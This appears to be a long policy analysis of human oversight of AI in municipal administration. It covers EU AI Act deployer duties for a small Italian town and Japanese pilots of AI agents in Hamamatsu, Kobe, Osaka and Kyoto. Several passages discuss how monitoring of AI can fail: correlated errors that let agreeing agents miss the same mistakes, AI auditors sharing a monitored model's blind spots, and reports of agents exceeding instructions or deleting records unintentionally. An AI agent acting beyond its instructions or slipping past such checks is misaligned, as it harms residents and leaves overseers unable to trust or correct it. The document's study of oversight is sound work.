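The town might also gain very little. Suppose an official needs 45 minutes to handle a claim without AI and 15 minutes to check the AI's work, which saves 75 hours a year. If training, the contract, the impact assessment and other paperwork take an average of 60 hours a year, the town saves only 15 hours, or about two working days, and still has to pay for the software.

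A town in this position might put the social worker's name on a chart and consider the duty fulfilled. Many organisations assume that an organisational chart is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The chart would show who the overseer is, but not whether she has been trained or has ever changed a recommendation.

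### Lawful ways to share or avoid the work

Article 26 requires a town to assign oversight to people with certain qualities, but does not require them to be its employees. Small towns can therefore share an overseer. More than 35 per cent of Italian municipalities belong to a union, a joint body that runs services for its members. According to ANCI Digitale, the average union has six or seven members and serves about 24,000 people.

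At the invented town's rate, a union of that size would receive 1,800 claims a year. The system would save 900 hours, and even if the paperwork took twice as long as in a single town, the net saving would be 780 hours. A 2 per cent error rate would produce 36 mistakes a year, and a doubling to 72 would be much easier to notice than a doubling in a single town. The members might employ around 140 people, which makes it more likely that at least one employee can work with data. But joining a union does not transfer every task to it. The towns would have to agree who may overrule the system and who answers for the decision, since Law 132 makes it hard to replace the responsible official with a committee. Italian towns already organise much of their social work through joint districts, so some could add this task to an existing arrangement.

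A provincial office could help with the duties that need contract and data skills, while the social worker continues to review claims. Under a 2014 reform, provinces may give municipalities technical assistance and, by agreement, prepare their tenders and monitor their service contracts. However, reforms in the same period cut many of the provinces' own staff, so a town should check that the office has someone available before relying on it.

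Support from the provider is the easiest option to arrange. The provider can train the social worker, explain the grounds for each recommendation, store the logs and produce monthly error reports. But Amagasaki's experience with a contractor that certified its own staff and deletions suggests that a provider is a poor choice to judge whether its own product works. A union or province could check the reports from several towns' providers against a sample of real decisions.

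The town can also do without the system. Help with heating costs often depends on household income and a few fixed criteria, so a simple calculation may be enough. The town could still use AI to transcribe interviews or draft letters, which would save some time and carry far fewer duties. For 150 claims a year, this is probably the best choice. Larger municipalities have more to gain from the system and more people to oversee it.

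### The dispute over oversight duties

Some critics think such duties do more harm than good. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty systems. Agencies and suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the human reviewer. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

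Others have since made similar criticisms in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions the assumption that having a person review the output preserves accountability. An opinion article in FedScoop points out that a reviewer can satisfy the formal rule while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

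The Polish job centres and the Joint Research Centre's experiment support Green's first claim fairly well, though neither involved a small-town social worker who knows the claimants. The second claim, that the rule makes bad systems acceptable, is harder to test because nobody can observe what governments would have bought without the rule. The claim is still plausible for the invented town, where a named overseer could reassure the council about a system whose error rate nobody is measuring.

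Defenders of the EU's duty can reply that it requires more than a person at the end of the process. A town may lawfully use the system only if the overseer is competent and has authority and support. A town that cannot meet these conditions has to find the money, share the work with others or go without the system. On this view, the law is working as intended when a small town gives up its benefits software because nobody can monitor it.

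This argument depends on someone enforcing the duty, and the town itself first judges whether its overseer is competent. The Act lets each member state decide how far to fine public bodies. So far, the EU has mainly responded to the difficulty of complying by postponing the deadline, and Italy has told its public bodies to manage with what they have. But in March 2026 the Italian government invited municipalities with up to 5,000 residents to apply for new staff with digital skills, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Avviso POC piccoli Comuni 2026* (2026). These recruits could oversee AI, although the scheme is for digitalisation in general. Governments may also spend more as December 2027 approaches, so it is too early to conclude that the duty will not make them pay.

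Green's proposal is closer to the Act than the dispute suggests. It would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before starting. Article 27 already requires public bodies to describe the risks and the oversight in advance, but they do not have to show that the oversight works, and the authority that receives the assessment does not have to approve it. A town could add both steps by testing the social worker on past claims with known errors and having the council vote publicly on the results before signing the contract.

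## AI agents in Hamamatsu and Kobe

Officials in an Italian town that uses AI for benefit claims oversee one recommendation at a time. An AI agent is harder to oversee because it carries out a series of steps and operates other software to reach a goal. It may already have changed a record or sent a letter by the time an official sees the result. In July 2026 Japan's internal affairs ministry set up a group to study which municipal tasks agents could take over and how officials could manage the agents. Hamamatsu and Kobe agreed to host pilots for the group.

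### The study group

The group first met on 9 July 2026. Osamu Sudo, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. Its ten members include legal scholars, a lawyer and officials from four municipalities, two of which are the pilot cities. The group normally meets in private, and the minutes of the first meeting leave out the speakers' names.

The ministry wants the meetings and the pilots to inform each other, according to 総務省's *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）* (2026). If a pilot runs into a legal obstacle, the group considers whether officials can interpret the rule differently or the government has to change it. In the following fiscal year, the ministry plans to add more tasks and places, and hopes several local governments will put the results into regular use.

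On 7 September the group heard from national, local and private experts about generative AI and how agents work. According to 日本時事新聞, on 4 November the ministry sorted the members' opinions into four topics: where municipalities can safely run AI, how to spread it across the country, who will help with it, and what agents should do.

PwC Consulting, which also manages the work in the two pilots, told the November meeting that only 8.9 per cent of the Japanese companies it surveyed used AI agents or tools strategically across the whole company to change how they work. Another 14.1 per cent used them in several important areas. Municipalities therefore have few Japanese companies to copy. PwC expects agents to match people at practical work by around 2035, but it has an interest in that forecast because it sells advice on such projects.

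The November papers contained no pilot results. The group planned to hear about progress at a fourth meeting around December, discuss agents in February 2027 and issue interim conclusions in March. It aims to publish a final report in about summer 2027, according to Jiji Press.

### Fixed workflows and agents that plan for themselves

The ministry's main paper for the first meeting divides agents into workflow agents, which follow steps that people have set in advance, and autonomous agents, which receive a goal and work out the steps themselves.

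Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) illustrates the workflow type with an official requesting approval for a business trip. One agent drafts the itinerary and calculates the cost, and the official confirms it. A second agent checks the trip against the office's internal rules, and a third checks the budget. If neither finds a problem, the system approves the trip without asking anyone else.

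In the ministry's hypothetical example of the autonomous type, a resident tells the municipality's agent about a move and asks it to deal with everything. The agent works out which procedures apply, chooses their order, operates several departments' systems and tells the resident when it has finished.

Workflow agents are easier to monitor because an office can test each step separately. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). With a fixed workflow, staff can find which step causes most of the failures and fix it. An autonomous agent may take a different route in every case, so last month's tests are less reliable evidence of how it will perform this month.

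However, a fixed workflow does not guarantee that a person decides. In the business trip example, the last approval is automatic. The ministry acknowledges that one could also classify agents by their autonomy or their power to act. For oversight, the power to act probably matters more, because an autonomous agent that can only write a draft is less dangerous than a workflow agent that can stop a benefit.

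### Why strict permissions are a problem

With ordinary software, an office controls its staff by limiting what they can open and change. A clerk with access to tax records could still look up a neighbour, and the office relies on her judgement and the rules to prevent that. The ministry argues that an autonomous agent, which has to plan its own work, loses much of its usefulness if the office restricts its access and operations too tightly. An agent that has to ask permission to use each system cannot handle a house move from start to finish.

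The ministry therefore thinks that offices need rules about what an agent may do as well as what it may open. Its paper gives three examples of what could go wrong:

| Problem | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| The agent collects information that an official would have known was unnecessary | Rules on data, set before use |
| The agent stays within its permissions but changes or deletes something nobody intended | Audit and monitoring |
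| The agent sends information to an outside service and exposes it on the internet | Control of outside connections |

The same paper also cites reports from abroad of agents exceeding their instructions.

The ministry is right that permissions alone can't define acceptable behaviour, but it may overstate how much strict permissions would reduce an agent's usefulness. An office can let an agent read widely and still require approval before it changes a record, pays money or contacts a resident. For a house move, the agent could fill in every form and then ask an official to approve them together. It would still do most of the planning and would lose only the ability to finish the task unattended. Monitoring is a poor substitute for approval when an action is hard to reverse, because a log records a deletion only after it has happened. The ministry's diagram includes an agent that completes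 several later steps while a person is still deciding whether to approve an earlier one. The software would need to hold those later steps until the person has decided.

For now, municipal networks also put a crude limit on what agents can do. After a large leak of personal data from the Japan Pension Service in 2015, the ministry told local governments to divide their systems into three zones. The zone for resident records, tax and social security cannot normally communicate with the other two. Many municipal systems also have no interface through which an agent could operate them, according to opinions in the group's November papers. Some participants want to move to "zero trust", which verifies the user and the device at each connection. That would make agents much more useful, but it would also remove a barrier that contains an agent's mistakes whatever its permissions are.

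### Moving-in notices in Hamamatsu

Both pilots deal with tasks from the core systems and start with observers following staff through their work. The ministry hopes this will reveal tasks that the national specifications leave out. Participants then look for steps that AI could take over or support, try a prototype or an existing product, and draw up a new procedure. They may decide that a simple data link would work better than AI.

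Hamamatsu's pilot covers the resident register. The ministry suggested that it focus on the notice people file when they move in from another municipality. The ministry's charts propose the following division of work, though the pilot may change it.

| Step | What AI or other software might do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Resident files the notice | Answer questions through a chatbot | Establish what the resident needs |
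| Check the contents | Find missing entries or documents, and show similar past cases | Resolve anything unclear |
| Check identity | Read the national ID card, or compare a face with its photograph | Handle doubtful cases |
| Accept the notice | Possibly assess it automatically | **Final decision, if the city keeps a person here** |
| Update the register | Possibly transfer the data | Correct the entry if necessary |
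| Notify the previous municipality | Possibly send a digital notice | Deal with replies and errors |

The table leaves open who makes the final decision because the ministry's charts differ. One shows AI supporting the staff who process the notice. Another, which compares several municipal tasks, shows AI assessing resident-register cases automatically. That chart includes a staff check after the AI's assessment for public assistance, long-term care and child allowance, but not for the resident register.

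Automatic acceptance may be reasonable for a family with complete papers and a card the machine can read. It is less suitable for someone who has fled a violent partner or whose living arrangements don't fit the form. A mistake in the register can also affect other services that rely on the address. The city could let the system accept simple cases and require a person to handle the rest, provided the city checks some of the simple ones at random.

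A Hamamatsu official told the first meeting that the ministry had partly misjudged the problem. Missing entries do not occur at the city's counters, because many residents no longer fill in forms themselves. Staff spend their time confirming what the resident wants and recording it accurately in the notice. The official suggested using AI for this work instead, and warned that Hamamatsu's procedures might not suit other cities, which check identity differently.

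This changes what an official would need to oversee. A missing postcode is easy to spot, but a misunderstood answer can result in a notice that is complete and tidy but wrong. The resident is best placed to catch this error, so staff at the counter could show them the notice or read it back before accepting it. This takes a minute or two and needs no technical skill.

### New public assistance claims in Kobe

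Kobe's pilot has higher stakes because it involves public assistance, Japan's benefit for people who cannot meet a minimum standard of living. Caseworkers are overloaded, and each new claim requires interviews, a home visit and many documents. The ministry considers this mixture of text and evidence well suited to AI.

| Step | What AI or other software might do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the claim | Find gaps in papers about income and assets | Talk to the applicant |
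| Register it | Transfer data from the application | Resolve mismatches |
| Look for other benefits | Search laws and programmes | Decide which ones apply |
| Ask banks and other bodies for information | Send online enquiries and link data | Interpret the replies |
| Order a medical examination if needed | Nothing specific proposed | Decide and arrange it |
| Find out whether relatives can help | Nothing specific proposed | Make the enquiries |
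| Visit the home and record the visit | Transcribe, summarise and suggest questions | Visit, observe and correct the record |
| Decide whether the household needs assistance | Make a first assessment | **Check the assessment and make the final decision** |
| Notify the applicant | Draft the notice | Make sure it matches the decision |

In the charts, the staff check comes after the AI's first assessment, so whoever makes the final decision may already have seen the AI's answer. Polish job centre clerks hardly ever changed the category their computer proposed. Kobe's caseworkers will know more about each applicant than those clerks did, especially after a home visit, but they could still record their own view before opening the AI's assessment.

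AI could also influence the result well before the final step. If a search omits a programme that the caseworker has never heard of, the file will not show the omission. A summary of an interview could change "my brother used to send money" to "receives money from her brother", and a supervisor who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

The plan has the participants evaluate their own ideas, but it does not set an error rate that the AI must stay below. Kobe could set one using old claims, including some refusals that were later reversed on appeal. It should count wrong refusals separately from wrong awards. A single accuracy figure could look good even if the AI failed most people with unusual circumstances, because their claims are a small share of the total.

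Time savings also need careful measurement. Ibaraki and Chiba Prefectures use generative AI for records of welfare consultations. In Chiba's joint project with eight cities, the average time to write a record fell by 22.1 per cent, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). But writing records is only part of a caseworker's job. If it took 40 per cent of the day, the same saving would free about 9 per cent of the day, or roughly 40 minutes.

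Several people at the first meeting thought the plans focused too heavily on technology. One said the plans paid too little attention to the residents who use the services, and another said improvement would require changes to existing rules and procedures.

### Osaka's commuting claims and Kyoto's invoices

Two other trials involve internal paperwork, where mistakes are easier to correct. The city of Osaka tested a workflow agent on the forms staff file about their commute. According to the ministry's paper, the agent could cut filing and review time by up to about 40 per cent. The city plans to try the approach on online applications in fiscal 2026.

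"Up to" means that 40 per cent is the best result, and the paper gives no error rate. Commuting claims are still a sensible place to start, because employees will probably complain if the city underpays them. They have less reason to report an overpayment, so Osaka would need its own checks for those.

Kyoto Prefecture has tested four AI agents for deciding whether to accept an invoice. An official submits the invoice, the contract and a delivery note or completion report. Three agents review these papers separately, one as the office that orders the payment would, one as the treasury would and one as the auditors' secretariat would. The fourth puts their findings side by side in a table.

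If the three agree, the prefecture assumes that the AI is unlikely to have made something up and reduces the human check. If they disagree, staff focus on the disputed point. Kyoto's digital department tested its agents in fiscal 2025, and other departments received trial accounts the following year. The prefecture is also testing an agent that reviews subsidy applications.

This could save a lot of work. If each agent wrongly objected to 5 per cent of correct invoices, independently of the others, staff would have to check about 14 per cent of the correct ones (1 − 0.95³) instead of all of them. They would also know which part of each invoice to examine.

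### When three agents make the same mistake

The danger is that all three agents agree on an invoice and are wrong. Suppose that each agent misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always fail on the same invoices, all three miss it 10 per cent of the time, so three agents catch no more of these errors than one would.

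| Invented results for 1,000 invoices with an error | All three catch it | They disagree | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| Half of each agent's failures have a shared cause | 808 | 142 | 50 |
| Failures always coincide | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The agents disagree less often when more of their failures overlap. A manager who saw few disagreements might conclude that the system was working well, even though the agents could be making the same mistakes.

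Recent research suggests that language models' errors do overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

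*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found a similar trend, with mistakes becoming more alike as models became more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also favoured models similar to themselves. AI has advanced much since both studies, so their exact figures may no longer hold. Neither study tested invoices, and the 60 per cent cannot replace the invented shares in the table, because it measures how often models agree when both are wrong. Two agents that can only answer "accept" or "object" will always agree when both are wrong, so Kyoto would need to know how often its agents are wrong about the same invoice.

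Kyoto's three roles may help with questions of judgement, because an auditor looks for different problems from the office that ordered the goods. They help much less if the scan has turned a 3 into an 8 or the supplier has forged the delivery note, since all three agents read the same documents. Using models from different companies would probably reduce the overlap in their errors somewhat. Ordinary software could add up the amounts and compare them with the contract, so some of the checks would not depend on language models.

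Staff should also check a random sample of the invoices on which all three agents agree. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the agreed invoices contain an error they would recognise. Checking 300 invoices at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

### How many cases people need to check

At the study group's first meeting, one speaker said that having staff check every case would not make the work efficient enough. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) recorded this in the minutes as a call to balance human involvement against labour savings. The speaker is right about tasks that take almost as long to check as to do, but whether a full check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error would cause.

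Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a year, and each used to take an hour. With AI, staff still spend 15 minutes per claim on the parts software cannot do, and checking the AI's work properly takes another 30. The AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and staff catch half the errors in the claims they check.

| Invented office | Staff hours | Time saved | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every claim | 750 | 25% | 10 |
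| Staff check a random quarter | 375 | 62.5% | 17 or 18 |

Checking everything takes 375 more hours and catches seven or eight more errors, which is about 50 hours per error. That would be a poor use of time if the error were a small overpayment for a train pass, but many people would think it worthwhile if the error left a family without money for food.

PwC described foreign companies that use set conditions, such as the amount of money involved or the AI's confidence, to divide cases between AI and people, instead of leaving the choice to individual staff. A municipality could do the same, with a person reviewing every proposed refusal and a sample of the approvals. That would protect applicants better than checking a fixed share of all claims.

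Another speaker thought that people alone might become unable to supervise more advanced AI, and suggested having AI systems audit one another in addition to human control. People may already be unable to review every case that some agents handle. The Digital Agency (デジタル庁) expects its agents to link dozens or even hundreds of steps. An official who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 steps would need an hour and 40 minutes to review a single job, and many such jobs would probably take less time to do by hand.

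The procedures in Hamamatsu and Kobe are much shorter, so a person can still follow them. When a job is too long for officials to read everything the agent did, they can still check the result, limit which actions the agent may take and stop it.

An auditing AI would be most useful for reading the logs. It could check every log and flag any agent that opened a file unrelated to its task, which is a narrower job than judging whether a family qualifies for a benefit. The office could measure how well it works by planting improper actions in test logs. But if the auditor uses a model similar to the agent's, it may accept the same bad reasoning. At a ministry meeting in March 2025, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research body, argued that combining varied AI systems was the key to addressing weaknesses such as false information, according to 総務省.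 The research on shared errors suggests that such variety is hard to obtain.

AI auditing would also not make the skill and authority of the remaining officials any less important, because someone still has to decide whether an alarm is genuine and whether to suspend the agent. A municipality with one IT official could easily end up understanding neither the agent nor the AI system that audits it.

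### Keeping what experienced officials know

The minutes also contain a more hopeful idea, that AI could store officials' tacit knowledge, which they have gained from experience but never written down. The Digital Agency plans to do this in national government by having officials write "skills" for agents on its AI platform for civil servants. A skill sets out the steps of a task, the criteria for judgement, the sources, the checks and the exceptions. Colleagues and other ministries could then use and improve it.

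A written skill has an advantage over a model trained on old decisions because officials can read it and object to a particular line. It could also make handovers easier in municipalities that rotate staff every few years. In Toyota City, veteran waterworks employees similarly wrote down which pipe breaks would cause the most trouble.

But some knowledge is hard to put into a procedure. A caseworker may sense that an applicant is hiding a debt without being able to say why. Before the girl in Tsu died, officials overlooked signs that no one had put on the form. A skill can only contain what its writer noticed, and it may spread the writer's bad habits to every office that copies it.

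A successor could also run the skill for years without learning the work. Whoever writes a skill should therefore include the reason for each rule and a few difficult cases where the rule did not apply. New staff could work through those cases unaided before using the agent. Each skill also needs a named official to revise it when the law changes, which will take time that the agent was supposed to save.

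### Reasons for a decision, and who answers for it

Japanese law limits how far an agent can act alone when a municipality makes a formal decision about someone's rights, such as refusing a benefit, because the authority has to give reasons. According to 総務省's summary, a panel at the ministry considered this requirement in fiscal 2023 and thought an official has to take part unless AI can provide adequate reasons. The panel also thought an official should correct the AI's judgement where a case calls for different considerations from past ones.

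The first condition leaves room for automation if AI becomes good enough at explaining decisions. If a household's income is 20,000 yen a month above its minimum living cost, a calculation can explain the refusal and the applicant can challenge the figures. But a refusal that depends on whether someone could reasonably work requires a judgement about health, local jobs and family duties. A language model can write a fluent explanation of either result, so fluency doesn't prove that the reasons given produced the decision.

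Fixed rules are easier to defend because, in principle, a city can tell a parent which rule put another child ahead for a nursery place. The city of Saitama uses a rule-based system to match children with places, a task that used to take staff about 1,500 hours and now takes tens of minutes. One contributor to the study group's November papers said that a municipality must be able to explain both the criteria and the process when AI decides such places. The contributor had not yet seen AI used directly for formal decisions affecting residents' rights, but had prepared a checklist of the risks.

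Responsibility for an agent's actions is less settled. The ministry's paper leaves this question open, as well as how an agent's actions relate to the authority's legal powers. Existing guidance mostly assumes that a person reads an output and then acts on it. Under one municipality's rules on generative AI, quoted by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, several officials check the output. The official who drafts a document must remember that the city will answer for it, and must tell the person approving it that AI helped write it. These rules work for a letter, but an agent may process a hundred applications overnight without anyone drafting or approving a document.

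Tokyo's guidelines of March 2026 go somewhat further. Offices should keep AI results traceable where this is technically possible and reasonable, name the person responsible for the work, and agree on responsibilities with contractors. They should also decide in advance what to do if AI causes unexpected harm. Tokyo also sorts uses of AI into blue, yellow and red categories, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). Staff can use AI actively for blue tasks and, with more care, for yellow ones. For red tasks, the metropolitan government will wait to see how technology and the law develop.

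Participants in the study group want agents' logs to record who delegated a task, for what purpose, what information the agent consulted and how it reached its conclusion. Such a log would help a resident or a court find out what happened, but it would not establish who was at fault if an official gave a reasonable instruction, the supplier's model misread it and the city had approved the agent's permissions. Participants said municipalities could not easily settle this alone and asked for national guidance.

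Privacy law creates another difficulty for the agent that handles a whole house move. Public bodies may normally use personal information only for the purpose for which they hold it, and the agent would use data from several departments. One speaker in July suggested defining the purpose by events in a resident's life instead of by each procedure, while still limiting use of the data to the defined purpose. This would be convenient for residents, but "moving house" could justify opening many files. A narrower solution would be to ask the resident which procedures to include and give the agent access only to the data needed for them.

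### The ministry's guideline and Kobe's ordinance

Another research group at the ministry is examining AI under general administrative law, the rules that apply across all fields of public administration. According to 総務省, its members met in January 2025 to discuss a survey of public bodies already using AI. They wanted to visit the offices instead of relying on written replies, question the software suppliers, read the contracts and find out how the offices and suppliers communicated after delivery. This approach is sensible, because Amagasaki knew little about the people working in its server room.

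By July 2026 the ministry was using this work to draft guidelines on the legal limits, or "guardrails", for AI in public administration. The official who described them hoped they would also be useful to municipalities. The guidelines could answer much of what the study group has asked if they specify which decisions need a person and what that person must do. A general instruction to keep humans involved would give a small town little more guidance than it has now.

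Kobe already has an ordinance on the use of AI, which requires a risk assessment before the city uses AI in formal decisions or similar work that affects residents' rights and interests. It also covers other uses that could seriously affect people's lives. In the minutes of the March 2025 meeting, a speaker evidently from Kobe gave the examples of benefits paid under the city's own guidelines, tests of well water and evacuation advice.

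That wide scope is valuable because harm does not depend on whether something is legally a formal decision. For example, a family can die if evacuation advice comes too late. The ministry's paper describes an agent that would one day assess disaster risks, set priorities and issue orders in real time. Kobe would presumably require an assessment before such an agent was used.

Kobe also bars staff from entering personal or other confidential information into generative AI unless the mayor has designated the system as safe. The speaker said the decision took account of whether the supplier trains its models on the data, where it stores the data and which country's courts have jurisdiction.

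The public assistance pilot will be a serious test of the ordinance. A first judgment about whether a household needs help clearly affects its rights, even if a caseworker signs the decision. A Kobe official told the study group in July that such uses need more careful assessment. The city could examine the risk of wrong refusals, whether caseworkers have time to disagree with the AI, and what they will do if it stops working. It could repeat this assessment after each major update.

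## Shared AI platforms and staff in Japan

Kobe has its own AI ordinance and a digital department to apply it, but a town with a single IT official can hardly test an AI system and has little influence over the company that sells it. The main remedy under discussion is to share AI systems, and the specialists who supervise them, through a group of municipalities, a prefecture or the national government. Japanese officials proposed something similar before ChatGPT appeared, and the mayors of small municipalities objected from the start.

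### The 2018 plan for half the staff

In September 2017 the internal affairs minister announced a study group on local government in 2040, as 今井 (2018) recounts in *自治体戦略2040構想研究会報告について*. The group's second report, from July 2018, has a heading about municipalities that could still perform their functions with half the staff. They would do this by making full use of AI and adopting standard systems. Neighbouring municipalities would also work together in regional units (圏域).

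The Local Government System Research Council, which advises the prime minister, took up the plan that same month. 堀内 (2019), in *第32次地方制度調査会「2040年頃から逆算し顕在化する地方行政の諸課題とその対応方策についての中間報告」の読み方*, quotes the president of the association of towns and villages, who told the council that there was strong wariness of a one-sided imposition from above. The president added that some mayors doubted people based in Tokyo could understand what local work was like. The president of the city mayors' association complained that regional units would discourage municipalities only a few years into their own revival plans. At a later hearing, five of the six national associations of local governments sharply criticised the proposals, while the governors' association did not.

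Lawyers and academics had similar concerns. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations issued an opinion in October 2018 from the standpoint of human rights and local autonomy. 榊原 (2019) wrote in *地域活性化と自治体戦略2040構想* that the plan seemed to throw away the idea of local self-government.

These objections are mostly about who decides, and do not show that shared systems would work badly. Who decides also matters for oversight, because a town may not have the authority to suspend a system that someone else chose.

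The council's interim report in July 2019 did not repeat the language about half the staff, and it used the term for regional units only when quoting the government's question. The plan for common software made more progress. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the council's work led to the law that standardised municipalities' core systems, though the standardisation ran late because contractors were short of engineers. Local government staffing has risen slightly since 2018.

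### Four shared systems

GovTech Tokyo, a foundation set up by the metropolitan government, provides Tokyo's platform, A1 (pronounced "Eiichi"). According to the internal affairs ministry, 53 of Tokyo's 62 municipalities were using it by July 2026. Officials can build simple AI applications on it without programming, such as a chatbot that searches manuals. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Driving Change with AI* explains that each organisation works in its own isolated space but can share finished applications with other local governments. Tokyo and GovTech are also building an application for public assistance caseworkers that will search laws and past cases and point out anything the caseworkers may have overlooked.

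Saitama Prefecture brought together municipalities that wanted generative AI and signed an agreement with the supplier, Shift Plus, so that each would pay less, according to Washinmura's *Saitama Prefecture* (2026), a translation of the prefecture's announcement. Fourteen cities and one town, Ina, planned to take part from April 2026, although Saitama has 22 towns and a village. Small places may join later, since the prefecture's shared transcription service grew from 18 members in 2021 to 34 in March 2026. For now, the agreement mainly helps municipalities that already had some capacity of their own. One of them, the city of Shiki, tried the same product in 2023, surveyed the staff who used it and wrote its own guidelines before adopting it in May 2024, according to slides by the city's digital section.

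Chiba Prefecture and eight of its cities jointly bought a set of tools for welfare advice. A chatbot directs residents to the right office, where software transcribes the conversation and masks personal details. An official then checks whether the text may go into the generative AI that summarises it. The project cut the average time for each record by 22.1 per cent, and about 90 per cent of users rated it highly.

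The Digital Agency runs Gennai, a generative AI platform for national officials. It offers general tools for drafting and translation, and specialised ones for tasks such as researching answers for parliament. About 180,000 officials are due to get accounts for a trial in fiscal 2026, and the government plans to start full use the following year, according to a 2026 white paper from the internal affairs ministry. The agency has also released part of Gennai as free open-source software. Municipalities can install it, or refer to it when writing a specification, instead of each developing something similar.

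Published descriptions of these systems say little about oversight. The entries marked "probably" in the table are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Shared system | Who tests it | Who sees the logs | Who handles errors | Who answers to the resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's A1 | Probably GovTech Tokyo for the platform, and whoever builds an application for that application | Probably each municipality for its own space | Unclear when one municipality copies another's application | The municipality using it |
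| Saitama's joint purchase | Probably each municipality, as Shiki did | Depends on the agreement with Shift Plus | Probably Shift Plus for the software and the municipality for the text | The municipality using it |
| Chiba's welfare tools | The partners measured time and satisfaction | Unclear | Probably the official who held the conversation | The city or prefecture that gave the advice |
| Gennai | The Digital Agency | The agency monitors use | Probably the agency for the platform and each ministry for its documents | The ministry using it |
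| A municipal copy of Gennai | The municipality or its contractor | The municipality or its contractor | The municipality or its contractor | The municipality |

The last column is the clearest, because a municipality that refuses a benefit has to defend the refusal whichever platform its staff used. Judging by the other columns, municipalities seem to be sharing software and prices more than the work of checking. In Tokyo, for example, a caseworker in one ward might build an application that leaves out a recent rule change, and ten other municipalities might copy it, probably assuming that the first ward had tested it. Each shared application could have a label listing the person who maintains it, the date of its last test and the cases used in that test.

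The Digital Agency does the most monitoring. By July 2025, about 800 of its own staff had used its platform about 50,000 times in two months, and the agency was sharing what it learned with them, according to the minutes of a government hearing. A later survey of 6,439 officials across the ministries found that they saved an average of 110 minutes a week, Jiji Press reported in *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026). That is just under 5 per cent of their standard working week. About a third of the officials said their hours had hardly changed.

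These figures, like Chiba's, measure time and satisfaction, not how often the AI was wrong or whether officials noticed. The operator of a platform with thousands of users could find out with fairly little work by having specialists check a random sample of its output.

Open-source code could help with oversight because anyone may inspect it, but a town's only IT official is unlikely to have the time or skill to do so. One specialist could inspect it for many towns. Inspecting the code also doesn't show whether the language model connected to it gives correct answers about a town's own rules. Someone has to test that with real questions.

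### Guidelines and specialists

Small municipalities lack both staff and AI rules. By October 2025, 737 local governments still had no guidelines on generative AI, down from 1,004.

Many of these places do not use generative AI, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The ministry's survey found that 81 per cent of the local governments that had adopted it had guidelines. About 850 had adopted it, so roughly 160 were using it without finished guidelines, though some were writing them. Only 38 per cent of those still testing it had guidelines. A shared platform could close most of this gap quickly if it came with a standard set of rules, but a town that accepts the rules without reading them will be little better off.

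Specialists are harder to provide. The ministry's December 2025 guidebook recommends a chief AI officer, but in most places this will probably be the existing chief information officer, who is often a generalist. Even the chief information officer's aide may know little about AI, so the ministry's working group on AI proposed a separate aide with expert knowledge. Nogata, a city in Fukuoka Prefecture, created such a post in May 2026, according to Washinmura's *Appointing a CAIO (Chief AI Officer) Assistant* (2026).

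The working group expected that few places outside the largest cities could recruit their own aide. It suggested that several municipalities appoint one together, or that prefectures hire specialists and send them to municipalities. It did not say how many digital staff prefectures already lend, or how many days each municipality gets. Those figures would be useful because an aide shared by 20 towns could give each of them about one day a month.

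Prefectures may not have many specialists to lend. In April 2024, 41 of the 47 had a chief information officer, but only 27 had an aide to that officer. A 2017 ministry study concluded that prefectures could take over only a limited amount of municipal work because they had cut staff and handed powers to municipalities. A prefecture that sends its only AI specialist to a town weakens the oversight of its own systems.

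Training every official is not a realistic alternative. At the working group's last meeting, in July 2025, one member said that municipal staff had no spare time to study the technology and might not need to. That seems right for most of them. But the group's report warns that staff who cannot write and read documents well on their own cannot judge what the AI produces. A town can get technical knowledge from outside, but its own staff still have to be able to read and write well.

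### An invented example: 40 towns, one system

Suppose 40 towns use the same AI system and each spends 100 hours a year checking it. The total is 4,000 hours, or the working time of a little more than two full-time officials. Pooling these hours adds no staff time, so any gain has to come from using them better.

Each town has 1,000 AI-handled cases a year, and the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of them. A check takes 15 minutes, and staff recognise half the errors they see. A town working alone spends 40 of its 100 hours learning how the system works, reading the supplier's notices and writing reports. A pooled team has 4,000 hours and needs only 400 for these tasks. It spends another 1,000 on random checks, which leaves 2,600.

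| Invented arrangement | Checks a year | Errors found | Errors found if the error rate doubles | Hours left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One town alone | 240 | 2 or 3 | About 5 | 0 |
| 40 towns that combine their records | 9,600 | 96 | 192 | 0 |
| One pooled team | 4,000 | 40 | 80 | 2,600 |

One town's count is again too small to show whether the system has got worse, but the pooled team would see a rise from 40 to 80, which is very unlikely to be chance.

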